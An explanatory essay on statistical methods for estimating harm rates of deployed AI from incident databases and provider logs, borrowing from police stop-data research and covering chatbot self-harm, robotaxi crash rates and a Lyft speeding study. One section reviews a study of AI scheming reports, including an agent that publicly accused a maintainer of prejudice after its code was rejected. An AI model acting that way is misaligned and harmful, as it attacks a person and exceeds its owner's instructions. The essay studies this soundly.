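# Detecting harmful behaviour in deployed AI from incident and outcome logs: what police stop-data methods can and cannot do

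## What AI logs and police stop records have in common

Most of what anyone knows about the harm done by deployed AI systems comes from records such as databases of news stories, company logs of conversations flagged by filters, and accident reports sent to regulators. People outside the company usually don't know how much a system is used, and the recorded cases are an unrepresentative sample of all cases. Researchers who study police stops have worked with similar gaps since the 1990s. They use records of officers stopping, and sometimes searching, drivers and pedestrians, usually to find out whether officers treat racial groups differently. Their methods carry over to AI only partly, and how far depends on how each kind of record is produced.

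### The records of AI harm

Here, an incident is a recorded event that caused harm or nearly did. The best-known public collections take their incidents largely from the press. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three of these collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD. After screening the records and removing duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. About two thirds came only from the OECD monitor, which clusters news reports, while human editors curate the other two collections. The organisations that provide or deploy the AI systems had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

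In a typical AI Incident Database entry from September 2026, an AI tool transcribing an Australian patient's appointment made up a reference to illegal drug use, which ended up in the patient's medical record. That entry covers one event, but entries and events often don't correspond one to one. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, note that a chatbot with millions of users can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and that a single entry covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to fraud accusations against a great many families. The press also prefers to report surprising and controversial incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the same database, warns that such data typically reflect "reporting behaviour more than occurrence".

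The provider, meaning the company that develops or runs the system and holds its logs, has a very different record. It monitors the traffic using a classifier, a second model or a person who decides which interactions to flag. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes finding cases through the company's own detection systems and through reports from users. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a monitor in which reasoning models use people's reactions in real conversations to work out what the assistant did wrong. Provider logs can also hold information that never reaches a newspaper. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists user prompts, the agent's written reasoning and details of the tools it used, all of which investigators need to find a cause.

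Providers mostly publish totals from these logs, and a total can change for more than one reason. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). Over the same two periods, the number of pieces of content it reported to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child abuse material, rose from 613 to 5,005. But the earlier page describes only hash-matching, which recognises known images, while the later one adds detection classifiers. Some of the eightfold rise may be more abuse and some is probably better detection, but the two totals don't show how much each contributed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an insurance index from such figures, lists this as a bias of company disclosures, which track how much a platform invests in detection.

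Mandatory incident reports and outcome data are also relevant. A few jurisdictions legally require some providers to report serious incidents to an authority, but these reports are usually not published. Outcome data record what happened afterwards, such as a self-driving car's crash or the reversal of an automated decision, whether or not anyone suspected the AI system at the time.

### What a stop record contains

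Police stop data exist largely because people sued. In February 1993 Robert Wilkins, a Black attorney, and three relatives sued the Maryland State Police for stopping and searching them on the basis of a racial profile of drug couriers. According to Clearinghouse's *Wilkins v. Maryland State Police*, a summary in an online archive of civil rights cases, a settlement in January 1995 required the police to keep computer records of every vehicle stop in which they used drug-detecting dogs, and to give the data to the plaintiffs and the court. In November 1996 the plaintiffs returned to court with those data as evidence that the discrimination was continuing. In April 1997 the judge found that they had made a reasonable showing and ordered the police to collect more data.

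Other suits and the first state laws followed the same pattern, but analysis lagged. In *Racial Profiling* (2000), the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, found five quantitative studies in the whole country and considered none conclusive.

Police stop datasets are much larger now. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, assembled records of 63.7 million stops by state patrols in 20 states between 2011 and 2015. A complete record includes the date, time and place, the driver's race, gender and age, and the reason for the stop. It also includes whether the officer searched, on what legal ground, whether the search turned up contraband (drugs, weapons or other illegal goods), and how the stop ended. Many states leave out some of these fields. In the states with search data, officers searched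 2.0% of the white drivers they stopped, 3.5% of the Black drivers and 3.8% of the Hispanic drivers.

The contraband field makes these records useful because it gives a rough check on whether officers had good grounds for each search, which the search rate alone cannot provide. The hit rate is the share of searches that find contraband. The term also applies to AI logs, where it means the share of flagged interactions in which a reviewer confirms harm.

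### Two chains of events

Both kinds of record are the end of a chain, and at each link most cases drop out.

| Police stop | AI system in use |
|---|---|
| An officer sees a driver | Somebody uses the system |
| The officer stops the driver | The monitor flags the interaction |
| The officer searches | A reviewer examines it |
| The search is a hit | The reviewer confirms harm |
| | Somebody reports the harm publicly |

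Knox and Mummolo (2020), in *Toward a General Causal Framework for the Study of Racial Bias*, insist that the sequence of police events should start when an officer first sees someone. An officer may have hundreds or thousands of these encounters in a shift, and they usually go unrecorded unless they lead to a stop or some other reportable action. Researchers do not know even the order of magnitude of the number that go unrecorded. An AI provider, by contrast, can at least in principle count its conversations, agent runs or automated decisions. This count measures exposure, the amount of use in which a harm could have happened, but outsiders seldom get the figure.

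The comparison in the middle of the table is less exact than it looks. Officers stop most drivers for ordinary traffic offences and search only a few of them on suspicion of something worse. A monitor flags interactions for suspected harm, so in terms of suspicion a flag corresponds to a search, and the flag rate (flagged interactions divided by all interactions) corresponds to the search rate.

The last row has no police equivalent in this scheme, and that step need not come last. A user can take a disturbing conversation that the monitor never flagged to a journalist, and a case that a reviewer confirmed may never become public. The AI chain therefore has two endpoints, the provider's log and the public databases, and nobody knows how much they overlap.

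### Exposure, harm and reporting

A simple identity holds the public branch together:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, whether or not anyone noticed the events. The reporting rate is the share of harmful events that reach a given record. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) also explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes exposure, harm rate and reporting rate. The equation is exact only if each entry is one real event, and the Dutch case shows that editors cannot always ensure this. The same equation applies to a provider's log if the reporting rate is replaced with the share of harmful interactions that the monitor catches and a reviewer confirms.

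In an invented example, two assistants, A and B, run for the same period. Reviewers read every conversation the monitors flag and judge each one correctly.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harmful conversations | 2,000 | 640 |
| Harm rate | 2.0 per 10,000 | 3.2 per 10,000 |
| Publicly reported | 100 | 16 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 2.5% |
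| Public reports per 100,000 conversations | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Flagged | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Flag rate | 4 per 10,000 | 6 per 10,000 |
| Confirmed harmful | 1,200 | 480 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 40% |
| Harmful but never flagged | 800 | 160 |

B's harm rate per conversation is 1.6 times A's, but a newspaper reader would conclude that A is more harmful, since A has 100 reports to B's 16. Dividing each assistant's reports by its number of conversations would still make A look more harmful. A's harms are twice as likely to become public, perhaps because A is more famous, and this outweighs B's higher harm rate.

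In this example, outsiders see only the public reports, while the providers also see the conversations, the flags and the confirmed cases. Nobody's records contain the two numbers everyone wants, the 2,000 and the 640.

Mengesha and colleagues attempted the separation on real cases in which US users talked to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and it encouraged them or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. From usage figures and OpenAI's own statistics, the researchers estimated that US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, from about 4 million to about 12 million, while those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. On those estimates, the harm rate fell from 60% to 33% while the number of entries rose sixfold. The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot,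 and under the researchers' own uncertainty model, the probability that use grew while harm per use did not is only 59%. Still, 12 entries for some four million harmful conversations suggest that real reporting rates are lower than those in the invented example.

### Three problems

The denominator problem is that a count of incidents means little unless we also know the exposure. Most of the gap between 100 reports and 16 exists because A has five times the traffic. GAO made a similar complaint about the early stop studies, several of which compared stopped drivers with a population that may not have been relevant.

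Selection bias is error that arises when recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones. Dividing by exposure does not remove it, as A and B show, and it can hide a real problem as easily as it can create the appearance of a false one. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed New York's stop-and-frisk data and found that ignoring unrecorded encounters may severely understate the racial disparity in police violence.

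The third problem, infra-marginality, concerns hit rates. Two monitors with the same threshold can have different average hit rates, because hit rates also depend on the risk distribution, which is how the probability of harm is spread over each assistant's conversations. A's 30% against B's 40% therefore doesn't prove that A's monitor has a lower threshold, meaning that it flags on weaker suspicion. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this with loans. A perfectly fair lender can see different repayment rates in two groups if their risk distributions differ.

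### Testing the officer, measuring the system

A deeper mismatch between the two fields affects every method carried from one to the other. Stop-data methods test the officer. Knox and Mummolo describe the claim at issue as causal, namely that the police would have acted differently if the same encounter had involved a civilian of another race. How many drivers carry drugs is a secondary question in that research, and it matters mostly because it complicates the comparison of officers' decisions.

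The main question for someone monitoring an AI assistant is how often the assistant causes harm, and the equivalent question about drivers is a side question in police stop studies. The monitor corresponds to the police officer, and the assistant's conversations correspond to the drivers. A police method applied unchanged to the log therefore evaluates the monitor. It might show, for example, that the monitor flags Spanish conversations on weaker suspicion than English ones. This is useful to know because an uneven monitor produces a skewed log, but it doesn't reveal the assistant's harm rate. From A's 4,000 flags and 1,200 confirmed cases, a provider can calculate how often its monitor is right when it flags a conversation. To calculate the total of 2,000 harmful conversations, the provider would also need to know about the 800 that the monitor missed, and comparing flagged cases can't supply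 that number.

Stop-data methods fit much better when the AI system makes the decisions itself. A model that approves loans, screens job applicants or removes posts is in the officer's position, and these methods are designed to test whether a decision-maker holds different groups to different standards. The outcome test, which compares hit rates between groups to reveal unequal thresholds, has a long history in lending and hiring as well as policing, as Simoiu and colleagues note. A defaulted loan or a reversed removal serves as the outcome, as contraband does in a stop record.

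Even the outcomes of moderation decisions such as account bans need careful interpretation. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against its bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of the number of appeals. This can't be taken as the error rate for all bans, because there were fewer than 4 appeals for every 100 bans, and people with a good case may be more likely to appeal, or may open a new account instead.

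## Incident counts without a measure of use

The simplest way to look for discrimination in police records is a benchmark test, which compares how often police stop, search or shoot members of different racial groups, relative to some measure of each group's exposure. Choosing the measure is hard, and the result can depend heavily on it.

In an invented town, police stop 300 Black drivers and 700 white drivers in a year. The last column gives the Black stop rate divided by the white stop rate, so 1.0 means the two rates are equal.

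| Benchmark | Black share | White share | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 20% | 80% | 1.7 |
| Drivers on the road | 30% | 70% | 1.0 |
| Suspects in crime reports | 40% | 60% | 0.6 |

The same 1,000 stops look like discrimination against Black drivers, equal treatment or leniency, depending on the row.

Census counts of residents are a poor guide to who meets the police. Knox and Mummolo (2021), in *The Need for a General Causal Framework to Study Police Violence*, point out that groups differ in how much they drive and that police don't patrol everywhere equally. Counting the drivers on the road accounts for differences in driving but not in patrols. Someone who passes three patrol cars a day has more chances of being stopped than someone who passes none. Crime reports and arrest records are meant to approximate how often each group gives officers a reason to act,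 but arrests partly reflect earlier policing. If officers have long arrested Black residents too readily, dividing stops by arrests will make the same habit look normal today.

Some of the dispute is about what to measure. Stops per resident measure how heavily policing falls on a group. That burden can be very unequal even if officers treat everyone they meet alike, for instance because commanders send more patrols to Black neighbourhoods. Stops per encounter come closer to testing how officers treat the people they meet, so neither rate can substitute for the other.

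The choice of benchmark can determine whether data on fatal police shootings show a racial disparity. Cesario and Johnson (2020), in *Statement on the retraction of “Officer characteristics and racial disparities”*, summarise decades of comparisons as showing that police shoot Black Americans more often than their share of the population would predict, but not more often than their estimated share of violent offenders would. The cited violent-crime result holds for the 90–95% of fatal shootings in which the person shot posed an immediate threat. For the rest, they acknowledge some evidence of racial bias. Neil, Bushway and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and ethnic disparities in fatal police shootings*, found that the Black–white disparity in shooting rates relative to population also varies by an order of magnitude from state to state.

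### A study without a denominator

The study that Cesario and Johnson were retracting had tried to avoid this argument. Johnson and colleagues (2019) spent more than 1,800 hours over three years collecting information about every officer who fatally shot a civilian in 2015. They found that the officer's race did not predict the race of the person killed, after controlling for the county's racial make-up and crime rates. They also reported that, with the same controls, the person killed in a typical shooting was 6.67 times less likely to be Black than white, and concluded that any disparity ran against white people.

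Every case in the dataset was a fatal shooting. It contained no encounters that ended without one, and Knox and Mummolo (2019), in *Making inferences about racial disparities in police violence*, showed why that is fatal to the conclusion. The study estimated the probability that a person was Black given that police had shot them. The claim concerned the probability that police shoot a person given that the person is Black. Bayes' rule connects the two:

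P(shot | Black) = P(Black | shot) × P(shot) ÷ P(Black)

All of these probabilities refer to encounters in comparable circumstances, so P(Black) is the share of encounters that involve a Black civilian. Writing the same equation for white civilians and dividing one by the other removes P(shot):

P(shot | Black) ÷ P(shot | white) = [P(Black | shot) ÷ P(white | shot)] ÷ [P(Black) ÷ P(white)]

Johnson and colleagues had data for the first bracket only. Using that bracket alone as the answer amounts to setting the other to 1, which assumes that police encounter equal numbers of Black and white civilians.

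Knox and Mummolo give an example in which police meet 10 Black and 90 white civilians in identical circumstances and shoot 5 of the Black civilians and 9 of the white ones. Most of the people shot are white (9 of 14), but the risk of being shot is 50% for a Black civilian and 10% for a white civilian. A second example concerns the officers. The bottom two rows of the table follow from Knox and Mummolo's numbers.

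| | Black officers | White officers |
|---|---|---|
| Black civilians encountered | 90 | 10 |
| White civilians encountered | 10 | 90 |
| Black civilians shot | 5 | 5 |
| White civilians shot | 9 | 9 |
| Risk to a Black civilian | 5.6% | 50% |
| Risk to a white civilian | 90% | 10% |

A dataset of shootings contains only the two middle rows, where the officers look identical.

In the version of the letter that *PNAS* eventually printed, Knox and Mummolo note that controlling for variables such as each group's crime count doesn't solve the conceptual problem. In their 2021 slides, they express the same point as a bound. With data on fatalities alone, the effect of a civilian's race on the probability of a fatal shooting could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the full range of possible differences between two probabilities. The data therefore can't show whether the study's conclusion was true or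 false.

According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020), *PNAS* first rejected Knox and Mummolo's critique. Johnson and Cesario then conceded in a formal response that their data didn't support the claim about white and non-white officers, but maintained that the findings "largely stand unchanged". Knox and Mummolo appealed, and *PNAS* published their letter in January 2020. A correction followed that spring. Critics quoted in Retraction Watch's *A study finding no evidence of racial bias in police shootings* (2020) called it an "opaque half measure".

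In July 2020 the authors asked for a retraction. "We were careless when describing the inferences that could be made from our data," wrote Cesario and Johnson, who said they went beyond a correction because the press continued to misuse the paper. They still considered the method valid for the narrower question of who was killed. Retraction Watch's *Retraction of paper on police killings and race* (2020) reports that they denied commentators' claims that the decision was political. By the time they requested the retraction, news outlets and witnesses before Congress had cited the result.

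Counting only deaths can also distort the racial disparity in police shootings. Nix and Shjarback (2021), in *Factors associated with police shooting mortality*, collected data on shootings that injured or killed someone in four states and found that 45% of the people hit survived. Black victims were more likely to survive than white victims, so the racial disparity was larger among non-fatal shootings. A record of only the most serious outcomes can therefore misrepresent who was involved in the wider set of events, separately from any problem with the denominator.

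### Bayes' rule and AI incidents

The same arithmetic applies to an AI incident database. For two products X and Y whose harms are equally likely to reach the database,

harm rate of X ÷ harm rate of Y = (incidents X ÷ incidents Y) ÷ (exposure X ÷ exposure Y)

Suppose 75 entries concern X and 25 concern Y. If the two products handle equal numbers of conversations, X is three times as harmful per conversation. If X handles 90% of them, it is only a third as harmful as Y. Ranking products by their entries repeats the mistake of Johnson and colleagues. Where reporting rates also differ, as they did for the invented assistants A and B, even the right denominator won't correct the ranking.

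Most published claims about AI incidents concern growth over time, and most analysts have no usage figures. They divide by a proxy instead, such as the number of users or the volume of online discussion. What they then calculate is

apparent change in rate = change in harm rate × change in reporting rate × (growth in exposure ÷ growth in proxy)

A proxy works if it grows at the same pace as exposure, even if the two differ in size. Counting users instead of conversations is fine as long as conversations per user stay constant. If exposure grows fivefold while the proxy grows 1.7-fold, the apparent incident rate nearly triples with no change in the systems.

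### Scheming reports on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for real cases of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned goals. News-based databases miss most such cases, so the researchers turned to X, where users post screenshots and links to conversations that went wrong.

The search required a mention of AI, a word suggesting either scheming or shock, and an image or a chat link. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 it returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, discarded 94.6% of them and left 183,420. These are posts that passed a lenient screen, although the abstract calls them transcripts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each one from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. On a test set of 52 posts, its scores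 agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers agreed with each other. 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents. About three quarters of those scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion. The incidents also include "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

The headline result compares the first month with the last.

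| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9× |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7× |
| Posts with AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3× |

The design has an advantage over the company totals discussed earlier. One model applied one scoring rubric to the whole period, so better detection in later months can't explain the rise. The two baselines also provide evidence that the rise isn't just people complaining more about AI. If it were, incidents should have grown about as fast as complaints, but they grew much faster.

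But both baselines measure how much people talk about scheming. That is at best a rough control for the reporting rate, and it doesn't control for exposure, since someone who runs coding agents all day may never post about scheming, while others may post about it daily without ever having run one.

Agent use may well have jumped during the study. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models for agentic work. As a rough comparison, the usage index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* rose about 19-fold from 2023 to 2025, or around 1.6-fold every four months. If agent use had grown only that fast, most of the 4.9-fold rise would remain unexplained. But it may have grown faster among X users, because agents are the newer part of the market and developers who adopt them early are overrepresented on X.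 Outsiders can't check whether those developers ran about five times as many agents in February as in October and posted about problems just as readily, but if they did, the harm rate didn't change.

The number of incidents divided by the number of posts that passed the first screen rose from 0.2% in the first month to 0.6% in the last. This ratio is in effect a hit rate. It could have risen because agents behaved worse, or because users learned to post a full transcript instead of an angry caption. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention better evidence as a possible explanation. The p-value they report for the increase (about 5 in a trillion) rules out chance variation in the daily counts, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

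The study lists more agents, heavier use and changed reporting as possible explanations for a rise in reported incidents, besides a growing tendency to scheme. It states that a true estimate of that tendency would need the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed and didn't. It doesn't rank models, although Claude and Gemini appear repeatedly in its examples, and it acknowledges that many cases may be plain malfunctions. Its suggestion that the data can indicate whether prevalence is rising or falling is less convincing, because even that requires a steady reporting rate, which nothing in the study establishes.

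The study provides strong evidence that deployed agents can behave harmfully, which takes only one well-documented case and no denominator. In the one incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and after the maintainer rejected it, published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

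### Chatbots and self-harm: a rate that went in at the start

Mengesha and colleagues set out to supply the missing denominator. Their framework starts with a precisely worded question about who is at risk, from what, and over what period. The analyst estimates exposure and harm for two periods, preferably from direct measurements and otherwise from combinations of proxies, and abstains if the evidence is too thin. The two trends then determine a class:

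| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| Use grows | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Use shrinks | Receding | Concentrating |

They classed the self-harm case as Mitigating, because on their estimates relevant conversations tripled while harmful ones grew only 1.7-fold, which took the rate from 0.60 to 0.33. (The paper prints the change as 3/1.7 = 0.55, with the division upside down.)

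The fall is less informative than it looks because of how the researchers calculated exposure. They first estimated how many people in the US used any chatbot each week, from ChatGPT's user numbers, the US share of those users and ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They used the same 0.15% throughout, so estimated exposure rose only because the estimated number of users did.

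For harm, they multiplied those conversations by the share of undesired responses, which they took from figures that OpenAI had published for successive models. The share was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Filling in the months with a straight line comes close to their 2025 totals of 12 million conversations and 4 million undesired responses:

| Period | Conversations | Undesired share | Undesired responses |
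|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| 2025 as a whole | 12.3 million | 33% | 4.1 million |

Dividing harm by exposure therefore gives back the rates used to calculate the harm. The 2024 rate is 60% because the researchers multiplied by 60%, and the 2025 rate is an average of OpenAI's percentages, weighted by monthly users. If every user count were twice as high, both totals would double and both rates would stay the same. The decline in the harm rate comes from OpenAI's own assessment of its models, not from incident reports.

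That assessment is also a weak basis for a national rate. OpenAI measured the responses on what it called "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a model may do better on ordinary ones. It published no results for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is an extrapolation. The researchers also applied the percentages to other chatbots, including companion apps designed to agree with their users. They acknowledge the gaps in OpenAI's data and the risk of generalising from one company, but still present the lower rate as a finding and conclude that chatbots "are becoming safer per use".

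The calculation does add an estimate of total harm, which depends on user growth as well as on OpenAI's percentages, but the annual figures are misleading here too. On the straight-line reconstruction, undesired responses reached roughly 640,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 130,000 in December, below the 2024 average of 200,000 a month. On that reconstruction, the claim that "absolute harm is increasing" gets the direction wrong for the end of the period. Mengesha and colleagues warn that their classifier can't detect a rise and reversal within a period, but they don't connect the warning to this case.

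The 58.6% weight on "Mitigating" comes from a simulation and is not a straightforward probability either. The framework allows each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then draws many random combinations. In a repeat of the calculation with the same formulas, the harm rate falls in roughly 82% of combinations and rises in about 14%. The framework takes the difference between those shares as its confidence in the direction, divides that confidence between the classes, and assigns the remaining 31.6% to "Unclassifiable".

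More seriously, the random draws treat harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers computed one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out of the rate, but an error in OpenAI's percentages would change the rate. The model wrongly lets the first kind of error affect the rate, and it does not test whether the percentages apply to ordinary conversations or to other companies' chatbots.

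The framework works better in their autonomous vehicle case, because the crash counts and the mileage come from different sources. The data could therefore have shown no decline in the crash rate. US regulators recorded 537 crashes with injury or damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. From industry figures, the researchers estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The 2025 mileage is partly guesswork, because it relies on the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry's driving, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone puts the 2025 rate between roughly 4.4 and 7.5, still below 9.4.

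### How much the proxy matters

For most AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to vehicle mileage, so analysts use whatever substitute they can find. In a case on wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, Mengesha and colleagues used the share of jurisdictions whose police have the technology, because nobody keeps an inventory of the searches state and local police run with it. That measure counts a department the same whether it runs ten searches a year or ten thousand, so they were right to leave the case unclassified.

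*Underwriting the Agent Economy* offers a fuller test, because its appendix pairs several measures of incidents with several measures of use. Its overall index of incidents per unit of use fell to 19.6% of the 2023 level by 2025, but the individual pairs vary widely. Entries in the AI Incident Database per dollar of business spending on AI models fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level, because entries about doubled while spending grew 25-fold. OpenAI's content moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell only to 87.5% of their 2024 level in 2025, with actions up 5.1-fold and messages up 5.8-fold. The spending comparison covers two years and the message comparison one, but the annual rates of decline still differ widely, at about 70% and 12.5%.

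Neither pair is obviously right. Spending leaves out consumers, who account for most of the recorded incidents. Moderation actions depend on how hard OpenAI looks for violations. Counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process, would add another distortion, since newer reasoning models use far more of them for the same request. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the combined ratio falls in 44 of 45 versions of the index that each leave out one or two data series. This suggests that the fall doesn't depend on any single series, but it doesn't rule out a bias that several of them share, which could arise if AI failures increasingly go unreported as they become routine.

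Even with better data, someone would still have to choose what to count. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes three options in health care. The first is to count every output a model produces, whether or not a clinician sees it. The second is to count clinical decisions in which an AI system made a recommendation and a clinician responded, though most electronic records don't mark these. The third is to count patient encounters in which any AI system was active, which is easier to approximate but treats a trivial background role the same as a decisive one.

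These choices can change the direction of a trend as well as the size of a rate. In a hypothetical hospital, staff record 20 harms linked to AI in one year and 30 in the next. Between the two years, the hospital switches on automatic risk scores that run constantly in the background.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Harm rate, year 1 | Harm rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 10 per million | 3.8 per million |
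| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 60,000 | 4 per 10,000 | 5 per 10,000 |
| Patient encounters with AI | 10,000 | 12,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 2.5 per 1,000 |

The company that sells the software could truthfully advertise a 62% fall in harm per output, even though the risk to patients rose 25% from the year before. Counting outputs is useful to an engineer looking for faults in the model, but it lets a provider lower its harm rate by generating more text that nobody reads. For a patient or a regulator, encounters or decisions are usually the better unit. Santoro would also break the rate down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, because an acceptable average can hide much worse results for one group. A rate per AI-assisted decision can't establish that the AI caused the harm, since clinicians working without it make mistakes too.

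## Measuring exposure directly: GPS data, mileage and usage logs

Analysts don't need a proxy for exposure if someone has recorded it directly. This is rare in policing, because police records begin with the stop. A ride-hailing company, however, tracks its drivers' positions whenever they are working, whether or not an officer notices them.

### Speeding in Florida

In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used 19,356,683 location pings to study 222,838 people who drove for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida between 2017 and 2020. Police were 24 to 33% more likely to ticket a driver from a racial or ethnic minority than a white driver travelling at the same speed, and minority drivers paid 23 to 34% more in fines. These ranges are nearly the same, so minority drivers may have paid more mainly because they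 got more tickets, not because each ticket cost more.

Lyft's app sends a driver's position every ten seconds. The researchers calculated speed from the distance between consecutive pings and added the speed limit from road data. According to Lyft, they obtained the state's records of traffic violations through a freedom-of-information request. They matched these records to drivers by licence number and time. Officers record stop times imprecisely, so the researchers used an algorithm to find the nearest slowdown that wasn't a passenger pick-up or drop-off. From the pings just before the stop, the algorithm then selected the one most likely to have prompted the ticket. It gave priority to roads with the speed limit shown on the ticket, then to the highest speed. The researchers took drivers' race from voter registration records and also trained a model to predict it from profile photos, names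 and home locations.

This design solves the denominator problem because the data include all the driving that didn't lead to a stop. It also avoids selection into stops. Police data contain only the drivers whom officers chose to stop. If officers stop minority drivers for milder speeding, the stopped white drivers were speeding more on average, so the two groups are no longer comparable. The speeds are also recorded by phones, so an officer who writes down a lower speed as a favour doesn't distort them.

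Summaries of the result can easily misstate the denominator. Beckwith's summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*, describes minority drivers as 24 to 33% more likely to get a ticket "during a traffic stop". That phrase implies a comparison among stopped drivers, which the study avoided.

Even with perfect tracking, the size of the effect depends on which driving counts as exposure. In 85.3% of the pings the driver wasn't speeding, and in another 11.3% the driver was only slightly over the limit, which police rarely punish. Averaged over all driving, the largest estimate is roughly one extra ticket in 28 years of full-time driving. But nearly all tickets must come from the remaining 3.4% of pings. If only that driving counts, the same estimate is about one extra ticket per year of full-time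 driving.

The GPS data don't show where the patrol cars were. The analysis controls for location, but it can't fully separate how often police see a driver from how harshly they treat that driver once they do. The data also don't show what the officer saw. Officers can't always make out a driver's race at speed, and they may react to a broken light or an abrupt lane change that GPS doesn't capture. The result also combines the decision to stop someone with the decision to write a ticket instead of a warning.

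Aggarwal and colleagues found no evidence that differences in accidents or repeat offences explain the gap, and they infer that officers acted out of animus. Their evidence counts against one justification, that minority speeders are more dangerous, but it doesn't directly show motive. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago cautions that the findings may not generalise beyond Lyft's platform or Florida. Lyft drivers need a clean record to keep working, so they probably speed less than most people.

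An AI provider's log is more like Lyft's data than like a police file, because it can include every interaction, harmful or not. But unlike Lyft, which held data on someone else's conduct, the provider holds data on its own product.

### Crashes per million miles

Self-driving cars have the best exposure data of any AI system, because a mile is easy to define and the car records every one. In September, Waymo (2026), the largest operator of driverless taxis in the US, announced its latest results, which cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The rates below, from Waymo's safety page, are crashes per million miles.

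| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human benchmark is harder to measure than Waymo's crash rate, because people don't report all their crashes. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without this, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust for underreporting of airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

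Waymo also adjusts for where the driving happens. The benchmark uses police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because human mileage is available only as an annual average. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is unfair to Waymo if its taxis do more of their driving at those hours than people do.

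A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company's fleet data give the rate of crashed vehicles, while official statistics often give the rate of crashes. The national figures are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first figure would make it look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

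Waymo's own staff produced many of these comparisons, and critics have objected to that. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, says we don't know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees, but quotes an expert who concedes that "It'd be more credible if it didn't come from Waymo".

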